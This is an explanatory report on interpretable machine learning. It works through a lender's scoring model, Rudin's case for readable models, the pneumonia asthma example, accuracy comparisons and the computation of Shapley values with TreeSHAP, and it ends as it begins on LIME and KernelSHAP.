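# Designing explanations for machine learning models: how model type and architecture shape what can be explained

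## What is an explanation of a machine learning model?

Machine learning produces a computer program, called a model, by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. This fitting, called training, sets numbers called parameters, which the model uses to compute an output, such as a score, from inputs, such as the facts on a loan application. An explanation of a model lets a person understand why it gave a particular output or how it produces its outputs in general. Researchers work on such explanations under two overlapping names, explainable AI and interpretability.

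Suppose a lender's model has three inputs: yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of dollars, and years in the current job, capped at four.

score = 2 × income − 4 × debt + 5 × years in job

The lender approves anyone who scores 45 or more. A training procedure sets the weights 2, −4 and 5. It starts from arbitrary weights, compares the resulting scores with the records of past borrowers, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have given higher scores to people who repaid and lower scores to people who defaulted. It repeats this until the errors stop shrinking. The lender's staff choose the records, the measure of error and the architecture, which is the model's fixed structure, in this case a weighted sum of three inputs.

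A trained model with three parameters is as readable as code written by a programmer, but one with billions is not. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that people design "the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge". In an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contrasted this with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because somebody programmed it to, but when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another. In this report, a model is opaque when nobody can understand its output by reading its parameters, even if the parameters are available to read.

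### The main families of model

The lender's formula is a linear model, which multiplies each input by its own weight and adds the results. A decision tree instead applies a series of tests, such as whether the debt is above 12 and, if so, whether the income is below 45. Each result leads to another test or to a final decision, and a person can trace the path that any applicant took.

Single trees tend to fit the quirks of their training data and do worse on new cases, so practitioners often combine many of them into a tree ensemble. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2021) describes a random forest as a set of trees that each train on a different part of the data and whose answers are aggregated. Boosting, the other common method, adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. Each tree in an ensemble is still a set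 of plain questions, but one applicant now follows a path through hundreds of trees, which makes the prediction harder to explain.

Neural networks are the third family, ranging from toy models to the largest language models. They consist of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. Molnar (2025), in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, points out that a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, too many for a person to follow from input to output.

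### Inside a neural network

A neuron is one hidden unit of a network. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and passes the sum through a simple function, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. The output is a single number, called the neuron's activation for that input.

Suppose the lender replaced its formula with a small network, and training produced a neuron that computes debt minus 0.3 times income, with negatives set to zero. For someone with an income of 40 and a debt of 15, its activation is 3. For someone with the same debt and an income of 60, it is 0. A person who inspected this neuron could reasonably name it "heavy debt for the income", although nobody designed it to measure that. Neurons in each later layer would combine the outputs of the layer before, and they would become harder to name.

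A gradient measures how much one number in the model changes when another changes by a very small amount. Training uses the gradient of the error with respect to each parameter to determine which way to shift it. Explanation methods mostly use the gradient of the output with respect to each input. In the lender's original formula, the gradient for debt is −4, so every extra thousand dollars owed takes four points off. In a neural network, the gradient differs from one applicant to the next.

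The transformer is the architecture behind today's large language models. It first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, meaning a list of numbers. *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026), a set of notes on an influential 2021 paper from Anthropic, sets out the rest of the plan. The vectors pass through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, the ordinary kind of neural network layer). A last step turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token. If x is the vector at the start of a block, the two layers do this:

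x′ = x + the sum of h(x) over all attention heads h

x″ = x′ + m(x′), where m is the MLP layer

Attention is the part that moves information between tokens. For each token, an attention head computes how much weight to give the token itself and each earlier one, then adds in information from them in proportion to those weights. OpenAI's researchers give an example from computer code, where a string that opens with a single quotation mark must close with one. At the end of the string, an attention step in their model picks out the opening mark and copies its type forward. The MLP layers work on each token's vector separately. They contain the units people usually call a language model's neurons, which is also how *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines the term.

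The running vector x is called the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so at any point it equals the original token's vector plus everything that earlier parts have added. *The Residual Stream*, an online tutorial, stresses that the parts have no other connection, so an MLP layer can use what an attention head computed only by reading the stream. The final vector is a sum with one term for each part, which makes the model easier to explain, although each term depends on all the terms added before it.

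Researchers disagree about how unreadable the neurons of such a model are. For years the standard example of an unreadable neuron was one in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Many researchers attributed such cases to superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026), an essay presented as a working hypothesis, argues that the field misread this evidence and that most neurons are now understandable, even in models with trillions of parameters. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The two claims could both be roughly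 right, because researchers can know what one neuron responds to without knowing what a million of them compute together.

### Four explanations of one refusal

In the lender example, an applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 15 and one year in the job. The score is 80 − 60 + 5 = 25. The lender refuses the loan, and the applicant asks why.

One kind of explanation is an attribution, which divides the model's output into amounts credited to each input. An attribution needs a baseline for comparison. A natural choice is the average applicant, who has an income of 48, a debt of 10 and three years in the job, and who scores 71.

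| Input | This applicant | Average applicant | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 48 | 2 | −16 |
| Debt | 15 | 10 | −4 | −20 |
| Years in job | 1 | 3 | 5 | −10 |

The contributions add up to −46, the change from 71 to 25. Debt made the largest negative contribution. For a linear model, these amounts are also the Shapley values, a standard way of dividing credit. The contributions depend on the applicant used for comparison. If that applicant had also owed 15, debt would have contributed nothing.

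The lender could instead state the rule that the model rejects every applicant whose income is 40 or less and whose debt is 15 or more. The rule applies no matter how long they have held their job, because even the full credit for four years would only raise this applicant's score to 40. Textbooks call such a rule an anchor, since it fixes the outcome whatever the other inputs are. It covers a group of applicants but does not show how close any of them came to approval.

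A third answer is a change to the input that would have reversed the decision. With a debt of 10 instead of 15, the applicant would have scored 45 and got the loan. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. Belle and Papantonis also illustrate it with a refused loan, which their applicant would have got with a permanent contract. A decision usually has more than one counterfactual explanation. Here, an income of 50 would also have been enough, so the lender has to decide which change to mention, and might sensibly prefer one the applicant can make.

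Or the lender could point to three similar past borrowers, who had incomes between 38 and 42, debts between 14 and 16, and a year or two in their jobs. Two of them defaulted. Loan officers may find this the most natural answer. But as Belle and Papantonis note, examples do not show which of their features influenced the model, so someone still has to look at the three borrowers and guess.

### Faithful or merely convincing

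A deeper problem with citing past cases is that the lender's formula does not use them when it scores a new applicant. Training used them only to set the formula's three weights. If the lender had used a nearest-neighbour model, which finds the most similar past cases and returns their most common outcome, the same list of borrowers would have been a complete explanation. Researchers use the term faithfulness for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's computation, as opposed to how convincing it sounds.

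An explanation can also mislead even when everything in it is true. Suppose a letter gives the applicant's single year in the job as the reason for the refusal. The applicant did lose ten points for it, but if they relied on the letter, waited three years and applied again with the same income and debt, they would be refused again. Checks on faithfulness generally use the explanation to predict what the model will do in an altered case, then run the model on that case to test the prediction.

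The distinction is especially important for language models, because they produce fluent accounts of their own reasoning on request. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind, which hopes its tools for looking inside models will catch "discrepancies between a model's communicated reasoning and its internal state".

How faithful an explanation is depends partly on where it comes from. The lender's weights are a built-in explanation, since the model's design makes them part of its own computation. A post-hoc explanation is made after training, without changing the model. LIME, a widely used post-hoc method, feeds the model many inputs close to the case in question and fits a small linear model to the outputs, which the user then reads in place of the large one. Molnar objects that such methods are themselves a sort of model of the original model, with their own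 errors, and so may be a poor basis for justifying high-stakes decisions. Counterfactuals are also post-hoc, but Molnar rates them higher here because they report the model's actual outputs. The distinction between built-in and post-hoc explanations is not sharp, since even the table of contributions above took some arithmetic on top of the weights.

A model-agnostic method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model. One example is finding a counterfactual by trying different debt values. A model-specific method uses the internal structure of one family of models and doesn't work on others. Pratesi and Guidotti's *Model-Specific vs Model-Agnostic Explainers* describes a method for random forests that relies on a measure of distance between trees, so it can't be used on a neural network, which has no trees.

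Explanations also differ in scope. The table explains one refusal, while the formula explains every decision the lender makes with it. For a large network, explanations of single outputs are much easier to get than an explanation of the whole model. Belle and Papantonis warn that explanations of single cases do not generalise to the whole model, and that small changes to an input can produce very different explanations.

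### What access allows

Which of these explanations a designer can offer depends on how much access they have to the model. Access can be divided into four levels: outputs only, gradients, internal activations, and control over training.

A company that rents a language model over the internet can typically only send inputs and collect replies. That is enough for every model-agnostic method. These methods follow a common routine, which Molnar sums up as sampling some data, altering it, getting the model's predictions for the altered data and aggregating the results. All four answers to the refused applicant are still possible if the lender's records are available for the past cases, although contributions and rules become estimates when nobody can see the formula. The routine cannot establish which internal steps led to the output. In the blog post *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, Henry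 (2026) points out that this opacity is a limit of access, not of the technology. Whoever holds the weights can read the model's internal state layer by layer, even if the science of interpreting it is immature.

Gradients make explanations faster to compute and more detailed. Estimating the effect of each pixel in a photograph by altering pixels one at a time could take a million runs of the model, but one backward pass through a neural network gives the gradient for every pixel. These gradients can then be turned into a saliency map, an image that marks the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. The method requires a model whose output varies smoothly with its inputs. A decision tree's output changes only when an input, such as debt, crosses one of the tree's thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't explain the output.

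A designer with access to a model's internal activations can describe the steps between input and output: which neurons were active, what each added to the residual stream, and which of them a given answer depended on. Finding which neurons an answer depended on requires intervening on the model as well as reading its activations. For instance, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, tested their hypotheses about language models by switching neurons off, or by moving their outputs to other layers, and observing what changed. Anyone who can do this can normally compute gradients too. Explanations that describe a model's internals are model-specific almost by definition, because they refer to parts that other architectures may not have.

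Only designers who control training can add new built-in explanations. They can restrict training to models that people can read, as the lender did by choosing a weighted sum, or alter the architecture of a more powerful model to make its parts easier to interpret. OpenAI's researchers did the latter by training language models with the vast majority of weights forced to zero, which left each neuron with only a few connections to trace. A bank that buys a finished scoring model cannot make either change.

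## Which models can be read as they stand?

The models that people can usually read are linear and logistic models, short rule lists, small decision trees and additive models.

People read a linear model, such as the lender's formula, one weight at a time. Most lenders would rather have a probability of default than a score in points, but a weighted sum can come out below 0 or above 1. Logistic regression gets round this by treating the weighted sum as log-odds. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Suppose training gives:

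log-odds of default = −1 − 0.05 × income + 0.15 × debt − 0.25 × years in job

For the refused applicant, with an income of 40, a debt of 15 and one year in the job, the log-odds of default are −1 − 2 + 2.25 − 0.25 = −1. The odds are e⁻¹, or about 0.37, and the probability of default is 1 / (1 + e¹), or about 27%.

Another five thousand dollars of debt adds 0.75 to anyone's log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.1. The effect on the probability varies. This applicant's risk would rise from 27% to 44%, but the average applicant's only from 7% to 13%.

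Some logistic models use whole-number points so that people can add them up by hand. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives one that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. It has five yes-or-no items, including two or more prior arrests (one point) and being 40 or over (minus one point). The predicted risk is 11.9% for a total of −1 and 95.3% for a total of 4.

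A rule list needs no arithmetic at all. Rudin's example, which an algorithm called CORELS produced, predicts arrest within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if they are 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if they have more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules have error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts that takes more than 130 inputs. Small decision trees work in much the same way. Keeping these models small is difficult. CORELS minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule, so with a penalty of 0.01 an extra rule has to cut the error rate by at least one percentage point. Rudin notes that older methods, which add conditions one at a time, might use 200 conditions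 where five would do.

### Curves in place of weights

A linear model assumes that every extra thousand dollars of debt matters equally. A generalized additive model drops this assumption and gives each input its own curve:

F(x) = f0 + sum of f_i(x_i)

Here f0 is a constant, and f_i is a function of the single input x_i, with a shape learned from the data. When the model predicts a probability, F is the log-odds. Logistic regression is then the special case in which every curve is a straight line. To read a prediction, a person finds the applicant's position on each graph and adds up the heights of the curves there.

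This model cannot represent a debt that matters only when income is low, because no input affects another's curve. The remedy is to add functions of two inputs:

F(x) = f0 + sum of f_i(x_i) + sum of f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Each pairwise term f_ij can be drawn as a heat map. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) traces this line of work from additive models in 1986, through the addition of pairwise terms in 2013, to the explainable boosting machine in 2019.

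An explainable boosting machine uses boosting, but each small tree takes only one input. The training procedure cycles through the inputs, often for thousands of rounds. For each input, it fits a shallow tree to the remaining errors and adds a small fraction of that tree's output to the model. All the trees for one input add up to a single curve, so nobody has to follow them one by one. The procedure then ranks pairs of inputs by how much of the remaining error they could explain, and fits the best few pairs in the same way. Repeating the training on different samples of the data gives error bars for the curves.

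### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

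A less accurate method, which learned rules, produced the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk below that of other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML*, his slides for a talk, that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The records showed how patients fared after treatment, but hospitals needed to know the risk before deciding on treatment. Hospitals that relied on a model trained on these records could have sent home the patients who most needed intensive care.

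The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The team could have corrected it, for instance by retraining without the asthma patients, but could not know what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women may also have received aggressive treatment and looked safe as a result. The team chose logistic regression instead. Its weight for asthma was also wrong, but the team could see and change it.

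Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with pairs to one of the original datasets, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed lower risks, which the original study had missed and which may have the same cause. The heart-rate graph showed that no values between 40 and 120 had been recorded, apparently because staff had entered every normal rate as zero.

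The designers proposed either deleting the asthma term or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deletion is simple because training shifts every term to average zero, so removing one doesn't bias the predictions overall. But deletion treats asthma as harmless, and redrawing the term depends on medical judgement, since these records can't show how asthma patients fare without the extra care.

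Deleting a term can also leave much of its effect in place. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained an explainable boosting machine to detect past heart attacks from survey answers. It detected 75% of women's heart attacks and 89% of men's. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced the average gap from 13 percentage points to 4. A gap remained because other inputs carried much of the same information. Also adjusting the model's constant for each sex reduced the gap to 1 point. Separate cut-offs for men and women worked about as well, even on an opaque model, so the fix did not require a readable model, although the readable model did show which other inputs were involved.

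### Where reading fails

Correlated inputs make weights unreliable as explanations. Suppose the lender records each applicant's income in two identical columns. An applicant's score would then be the same whether the columns' weights were 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 5 and −3, although the −3 seems to penalise income. Real inputs rarely match this closely, but the effect is common. The apartment price model used in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) had a negative weight on the total number of rooms because it also counted bedrooms and bathrooms.

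Curves have the same weakness. Pairs of features add another, because a designer could move part of the income curve into the heat map for income and debt, changing both pictures without changing any prediction. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) reviews several such ambiguities and urges caution in calling these models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses.

Size is another obstacle. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model of hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 terms, but showed only the six largest contributions for each of three patients. One patient had a 93% predicted chance of returning within 30 days, against an average of about 9%. The six terms add about 1.5 to this patient's log-odds, less than a third of the total difference from the average. Four of them count hospital stays over different periods (ever, the past year, the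 past six months and the past three months). These counts overlap, so the division of credit between them means little.

A reader can also interpret a weight only if they know what its input measures. If the lender added a number taken from inside a neural network that had processed the applicant's bank statements, the formula would still be linear, but nobody could say what a weight of 3 on that number meant. Even familiar labels can mislead. In the pneumonia data, a blood urea level of zero usually meant that nobody had ordered the test or that staff assumed a normal result.

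### Do people make better decisions with a readable model?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, whom they recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of Manhattan apartments with the help of a linear model. The simpler version was:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Participants saw either this model or one with eight inputs, with or without its weights. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model. After ten practice apartments, participants went through twelve more. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

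In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-input formula guessed the model's predictions best. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model without its weights. Following them would have helped, since the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

The last apartment was chosen so that the formula would get its price wrong. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula priced it too high, at $1,516,000, because it added the full value of each bathroom. People who could see the formula's weights corrected this error less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US median, gave the same results.

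The researchers suspected that the weights overloaded people with information and distracted them from the odd apartment. Two further experiments were consistent with this. In the first, 1,000 people made their own estimates before seeing any model, and visible weights no longer did harm. In the final experiment, with 800 people, the harm returned but essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual layout.

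The participants were laypeople working with one simple model, so the results may not apply to doctors or loan officers, though professionals also misread explanation tools. The formula did help the researchers, who designed the trap by reading the weights and noticing how much the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. The pneumonia project also benefited from inspecting a model before anyone relied on it. There is better evidence for inspecting readable models in this way than for showing people the weights while they make individual decisions.

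### Rudin's argument and the replies

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of opaque ones with post-hoc explanations. If an explanation matched an opaque model in every case, people could use the explanation and discard the model. So every such explanation must be wrong in some cases, and one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time.

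An explanation can also match a model's outputs without describing how the model produces them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might use only age, criminal history and other inputs that correlate with race. Complicated tools are also prone to data-entry errors. If people mistype 1% of the answers that COMPAS requires, more than half of all forms will contain an error.

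This argument would be weaker if readable models were much less accurate. Rudin says they usually aren't, at least for tables whose columns have a natural meaning. One reason Rudin gives is the Rashomon effect, which is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Because data are finite, the set of models with close to the best accuracy may be large, and a large and varied set probably includes some simple models. Rudin's indirect evidence is that very different methods, such as random forests and neural networks, often perform alike on the same dataset. This makes accurate readable models likely but does not prove that one exists for a given problem.

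Rudin suggests a rule against using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

One reply is that counterfactuals, though post-hoc, describe the model's actual outputs and do not replace the model. Rudin objects that the smallest change that would alter the output may differ from person to person, and that counterfactuals do not help people weigh facts the model leaves out. These are good reasons to call counterfactuals incomplete, but not unfaithful.

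The Rashomon effect is also a problem for readable models. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that additive models with similar accuracy can have noticeably different curves. An applicant might lose most points for debt under one model and for income under another. Each model's curves would accurately show how it scores applicants, but the choice between the models would be partly arbitrary. Rudin accepts that a small change in the data can produce a completely different model, and sees an advantage in letting experts pick one that makes sense to them.

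Rudin concedes that readable models can take considerable expertise and computation to build, and that many organisations lack the staff. The argument for them is strongest for tabular data. For images, Rudin points to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images. Concept bottlenecks, a related approach, route predictions through human-named concepts. For language, Gao and colleagues report that transparent models historically lacked the expressive power for complex tasks.

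### What readability costs in accuracy

The table gives AUC for the two hospital datasets of Caruana and colleagues and for the heart-attack survey of Bin Tareaf and colleagues.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmissions | Past heart attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 | 0.8405 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 | 0.8430 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 | 0.8407 |
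| Boosted trees (best result) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 | 0.8439 |
| TabICL (pretrained) | not tested | not tested | 0.8440 |

The additive model is the best or within about 0.001 of the best on all three. Logistic regression falls well behind on readmissions, so the simplest models can give significantly worse predictions.

The survey covered 442,067 people, and the choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of model. Removing two inputs that mostly reflect an existing heart diagnosis lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, while even logistic regression came within 0.004 of the best result. Complex models therefore had little advantage on this dataset. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy where interactions among many inputs dominate, but remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

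Readable models also differ in how well they predict. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines ranked first at predicting quantities, while plain linear models ranked near the bottom. For yes-or-no outcomes, explainable boosting machines had a slight edge, but most of the others had no stable ranking.

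The newest competitors are pretrained models for tables, such as TabICL and TabPFN. As *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes, developers train a transformer on many tables, usually artificial ones. A user then supplies a new table in which some outcomes are known, and the model predicts the rest without further training.

These models have advanced quickly on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets that ranks methods by Elo, the chess rating system. A random forest with default settings is fixed at 1,000, and *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. In the original *TabArena* (2025) results, an ensemble of ordinary neural networks led with 1,569, and the second version of TabPFN had 1,414. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports that by November 2026, the pretrained model Seldon had 1,904 and ranked only fourth.

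Elo ratings count wins regardless of margin, and the margins are often modest. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports average scores across 49 classification datasets of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees. Medical results are mixed. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scores 0.842 on a diabetes dataset, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost, but 0.792 on MIMIC intensive-care records, compared with 0.819 for XGBoost.

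The accuracy gap between readable models and the best opaque ones has probably widened since Rudin wrote, at least on some tables, because the opaque models have improved. Pretrained models are also harder to read than the methods they replace. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes their processing as opaque, though it finds some interpretable structure inside. They can also be slow. In the heart-attack study, TabICL took 19 minutes to score 88,413 people, while the explainable boosting machine took a tenth of a second.

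The lender can't tell from these averages how much accuracy it would lose on its own records by using a readable model. It could find out by training an additive model alongside the best opaque one and comparing the two on borrowers left out of the training data, much as Rudin's weaker proposal would require.

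## Why can some models be explained exactly and others only approximately?

If the lender chooses an opaque model, it cannot read each input's contribution from a formula, but it can still define what the contributions should be. The usual definition is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. For some opaque models, including large tree ensembles, the lender can compute these values exactly.

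Suppose the lender trains a small decision tree on 100 past borrowers to predict the chance of default:

- Debt of 12 or less (60 borrowers): 10%
- Debt above 12 and income below 45 (20 borrowers): 60%
- Debt above 12 and income of 45 or more (20 borrowers): 20%

The refused applicant, with an income of 40 and a debt of 15, gets a prediction of 60%. The average prediction is 22%, so the attribution method must split the difference of 38 percentage points between debt and income. This requires a prediction for each set of known inputs. If only the debt is known, the applicant could be in either of the last two groups, which are equally large, so the prediction is their average, 40%. If only the income is known, the prediction is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 60% = 30%.

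Adding debt first raises the prediction from 22 to 40, and adding income then raises it to 60, so debt gets 18 points and income gets 20. In the other order, income gets 8 points and debt gets 30. Each feature's Shapley value is its average over both orders, which is 24 for debt and 14 for income.

For n inputs, the formula is:

φ_i = sum over all sets S of the other inputs of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

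Here v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are known, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before input i. Three inputs have only 8 subsets, but the 46 inputs of the pneumonia data have about 70 trillion. For an arbitrary model, an input's effect could differ in every subset, so no general method can skip any of them.

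*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard argument for accepting this drawback. Once v is fixed, Shapley values are the only attributions that add up to the model's output, give zero to an input that never changes v, and never reduce an input's credit when the model changes to depend on it more. An older shortcut for trees lacks the last property because it uses only the order the tree tests the inputs in. In the lender's tree, it would give debt 18 and income 20, which reverses their ranking.

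### Two ways to leave an input out

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the formula does not settle how to compute v(S). *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways to handle missing inputs. Baseline values replace each one with a fixed stand-in. Interventional values replace them with values from other cases, whether or not those cases match the known inputs, and average the results. Conditional values do the same but use only cases that match the known inputs.

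The last two can disagree sharply when inputs are correlated. Suppose a model outputs 10 × x1, and a second input, x2, is an exact copy of x1. Both equal 1 in half the data and 0 in the rest. In the case to explain, both equal 1.

| Known inputs | Interventional prediction | Conditional prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| x1 only | 10 | 10 |
| x2 only | 5 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

Under interventional replacement, x1 adds 5 in either order and x2 adds nothing, so the credits are 5 and 0. Under conditioning, whichever input comes first adds 5 because its value determines the other's. Averaging over the two orders gives each input a credit of 2.5.

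The interventional answer describes the model's computation. Changing x2 alone would not affect the output, so this is the version to use for finding errors in a model or telling an applicant what to change. But computing it requires running the model on the case x1 = 1, x2 = 0, which never occurs in the data.

The conditional answer describes how informative each input is about the output. It is useful for finding proxies, such as a postcode that predicts a lender's decisions because it correlates with income. It is misleading as an account of what the model uses, because it can assign importance to an input that the model never uses. Rudin made the same objection to ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS.

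### How TreeSHAP avoids the enumeration

Lundberg and colleagues' TreeSHAP algorithm computes Shapley values for trees without listing every subset of features. If an ensemble sums or averages its trees, its Shapley values are the sum or average of the trees' Shapley values, so the algorithm can handle one tree at a time. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) also begins its derivation by reducing the ensemble to single trees.

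In a tree, v(S) is a weighted sum of the predictions at the leaves, which are the final groups. Each leaf's weight is the product of one factor for each input tested on the way to that leaf. If the input is known, its factor is 1 when the applicant's value leads towards the leaf and 0 when it leads away. If the input is unknown, its factor is the share of training cases that went towards the leaf at that test.

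A leaf's credit to debt is therefore its prediction, times the change in debt's factor when debt becomes known, times the average of the other factors:

| Leaf | Prediction | Change in debt's factor | Average factor for income | Credit to debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt 12 or less | 10 | 0 − 0.6 | not tested | −6 |
| Debt above 12, income below 45 | 60 | 1 − 0.4 | 0.75 | 27 |
| Debt above 12, income 45 or more | 20 | 1 − 0.4 | 0.25 | 3 |

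The credits add up to 24, as before. For the middle leaf, income's factor is 1 when income is known and 0.5 when it isn't, which averages to 0.75.

On a longer path, the average runs over every subset of the other inputs on that path. The algorithm still avoids listing these subsets by keeping one running total for each subset size, since the Shapley formula weights subsets by size. At each new test on the path, it updates every total to account for subsets that include the new input and subsets that leave it out. At the leaf, it reverses the update for one input at a time to get the average for that input.

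With T trees, at most L leaves per tree and a maximum depth of D, the number of steps grows as T × L × D². Listing the subsets of M inputs would make it grow as T × L × M × 2^M. For 1,000 trees of depth 6 and 46 inputs, the first method takes about 2 million steps and the second about 200 billion billion.

Lundberg and colleagues estimated that, for a kidney disease dataset with 333 inputs, methods that only query the model would need almost two days of processor time to explain the predictions with little noise. Measuring interactions between pairs of inputs as well would take more than three years. An interaction is the part of an effect that appears only when both inputs are known. In the lender's tree, the interaction between debt and income is 60 − 40 − 30 + 22 = 12 points. The Shapley values split this equally, so 6 of debt's 24 points and 6 of income's 14 come from the interaction.

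TreeSHAP can still be slow on large datasets. *GPUTreeShap* (2020) reports that explaining an ensemble's predictions can take longer than training the ensemble, and it runs the computation in parallel on a graphics processor. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) uses polynomial arithmetic to reduce the computation to linear time.

### Path-dependent and interventional TreeSHAP

The version described so far is called path-dependent, because it fills in unknown inputs using the shares of training cases at each branch. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) classifies it as an approximation to conditional Shapley values. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) give a small example of the error in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*. Their dataset has six cases with two yes-or-no inputs, and the tree tests x1 before x2. Of the three cases with x2 = 0, two have x1 =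 0, so the correct conditional prediction weights x1 = 0 by 2/3 and x1 = 1 by 1/3. TreeSHAP weights each by 1/2, because at the first branch it uses the shares among all six cases.

The result also depends on the tree's structure. For the model that outputs 10 × x1, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives x1 a credit of 5 and x2 a credit of 0 if the tree tests only x1. A tree that needlessly tests x2 before x1 can compute the same output for every input, yet each feature then gets a credit of 2.5.

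Interventional TreeSHAP avoids this by comparing the applicant with one background case at a time. Suppose the background borrower has an income of 60 and a debt of 10. At the debt test, the two people go different ways, so the algorithm follows both branches and records whose value each branch used. If they had agreed, it would have followed only one. Below the applicant's branch they disagree again about income. The three leaves that it reaches cover all the possible mixtures of the two people:

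- The borrower's debt with either income: 10%
- The applicant's debt and the borrower's income: 20%
- The applicant's debt and income: 60%

Debt adds 10 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, which averages to 30. Income adds nothing if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, which averages to 20. In a larger tree, the algorithm calculates each leaf's weight from two counts. The first is how many distinct inputs along the path send the applicant and the background case down different branches, and the second is for how many of those the path follows the applicant's value. The algorithm repeats this for other background cases (Lundberg and colleagues used 200) and averages the results. The computation grows with the number of leaves times the number of background cases, and the result is exact for the background cases chosen.

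Users need to check which version of TreeSHAP they have. Lundberg and colleagues made the path-dependent version their default, while Marzouk and colleagues describe TreeSHAP as typically interventional. Neither version has random error, but only the interventional one depends solely on the model's outputs and the background cases.

### LIME and KernelSHAP

A designer who can't use the model's structure has to estimate an explanation by running the model on altered inputs. LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a linear model to the outputs, but they choose and weight the altered inputs differently.

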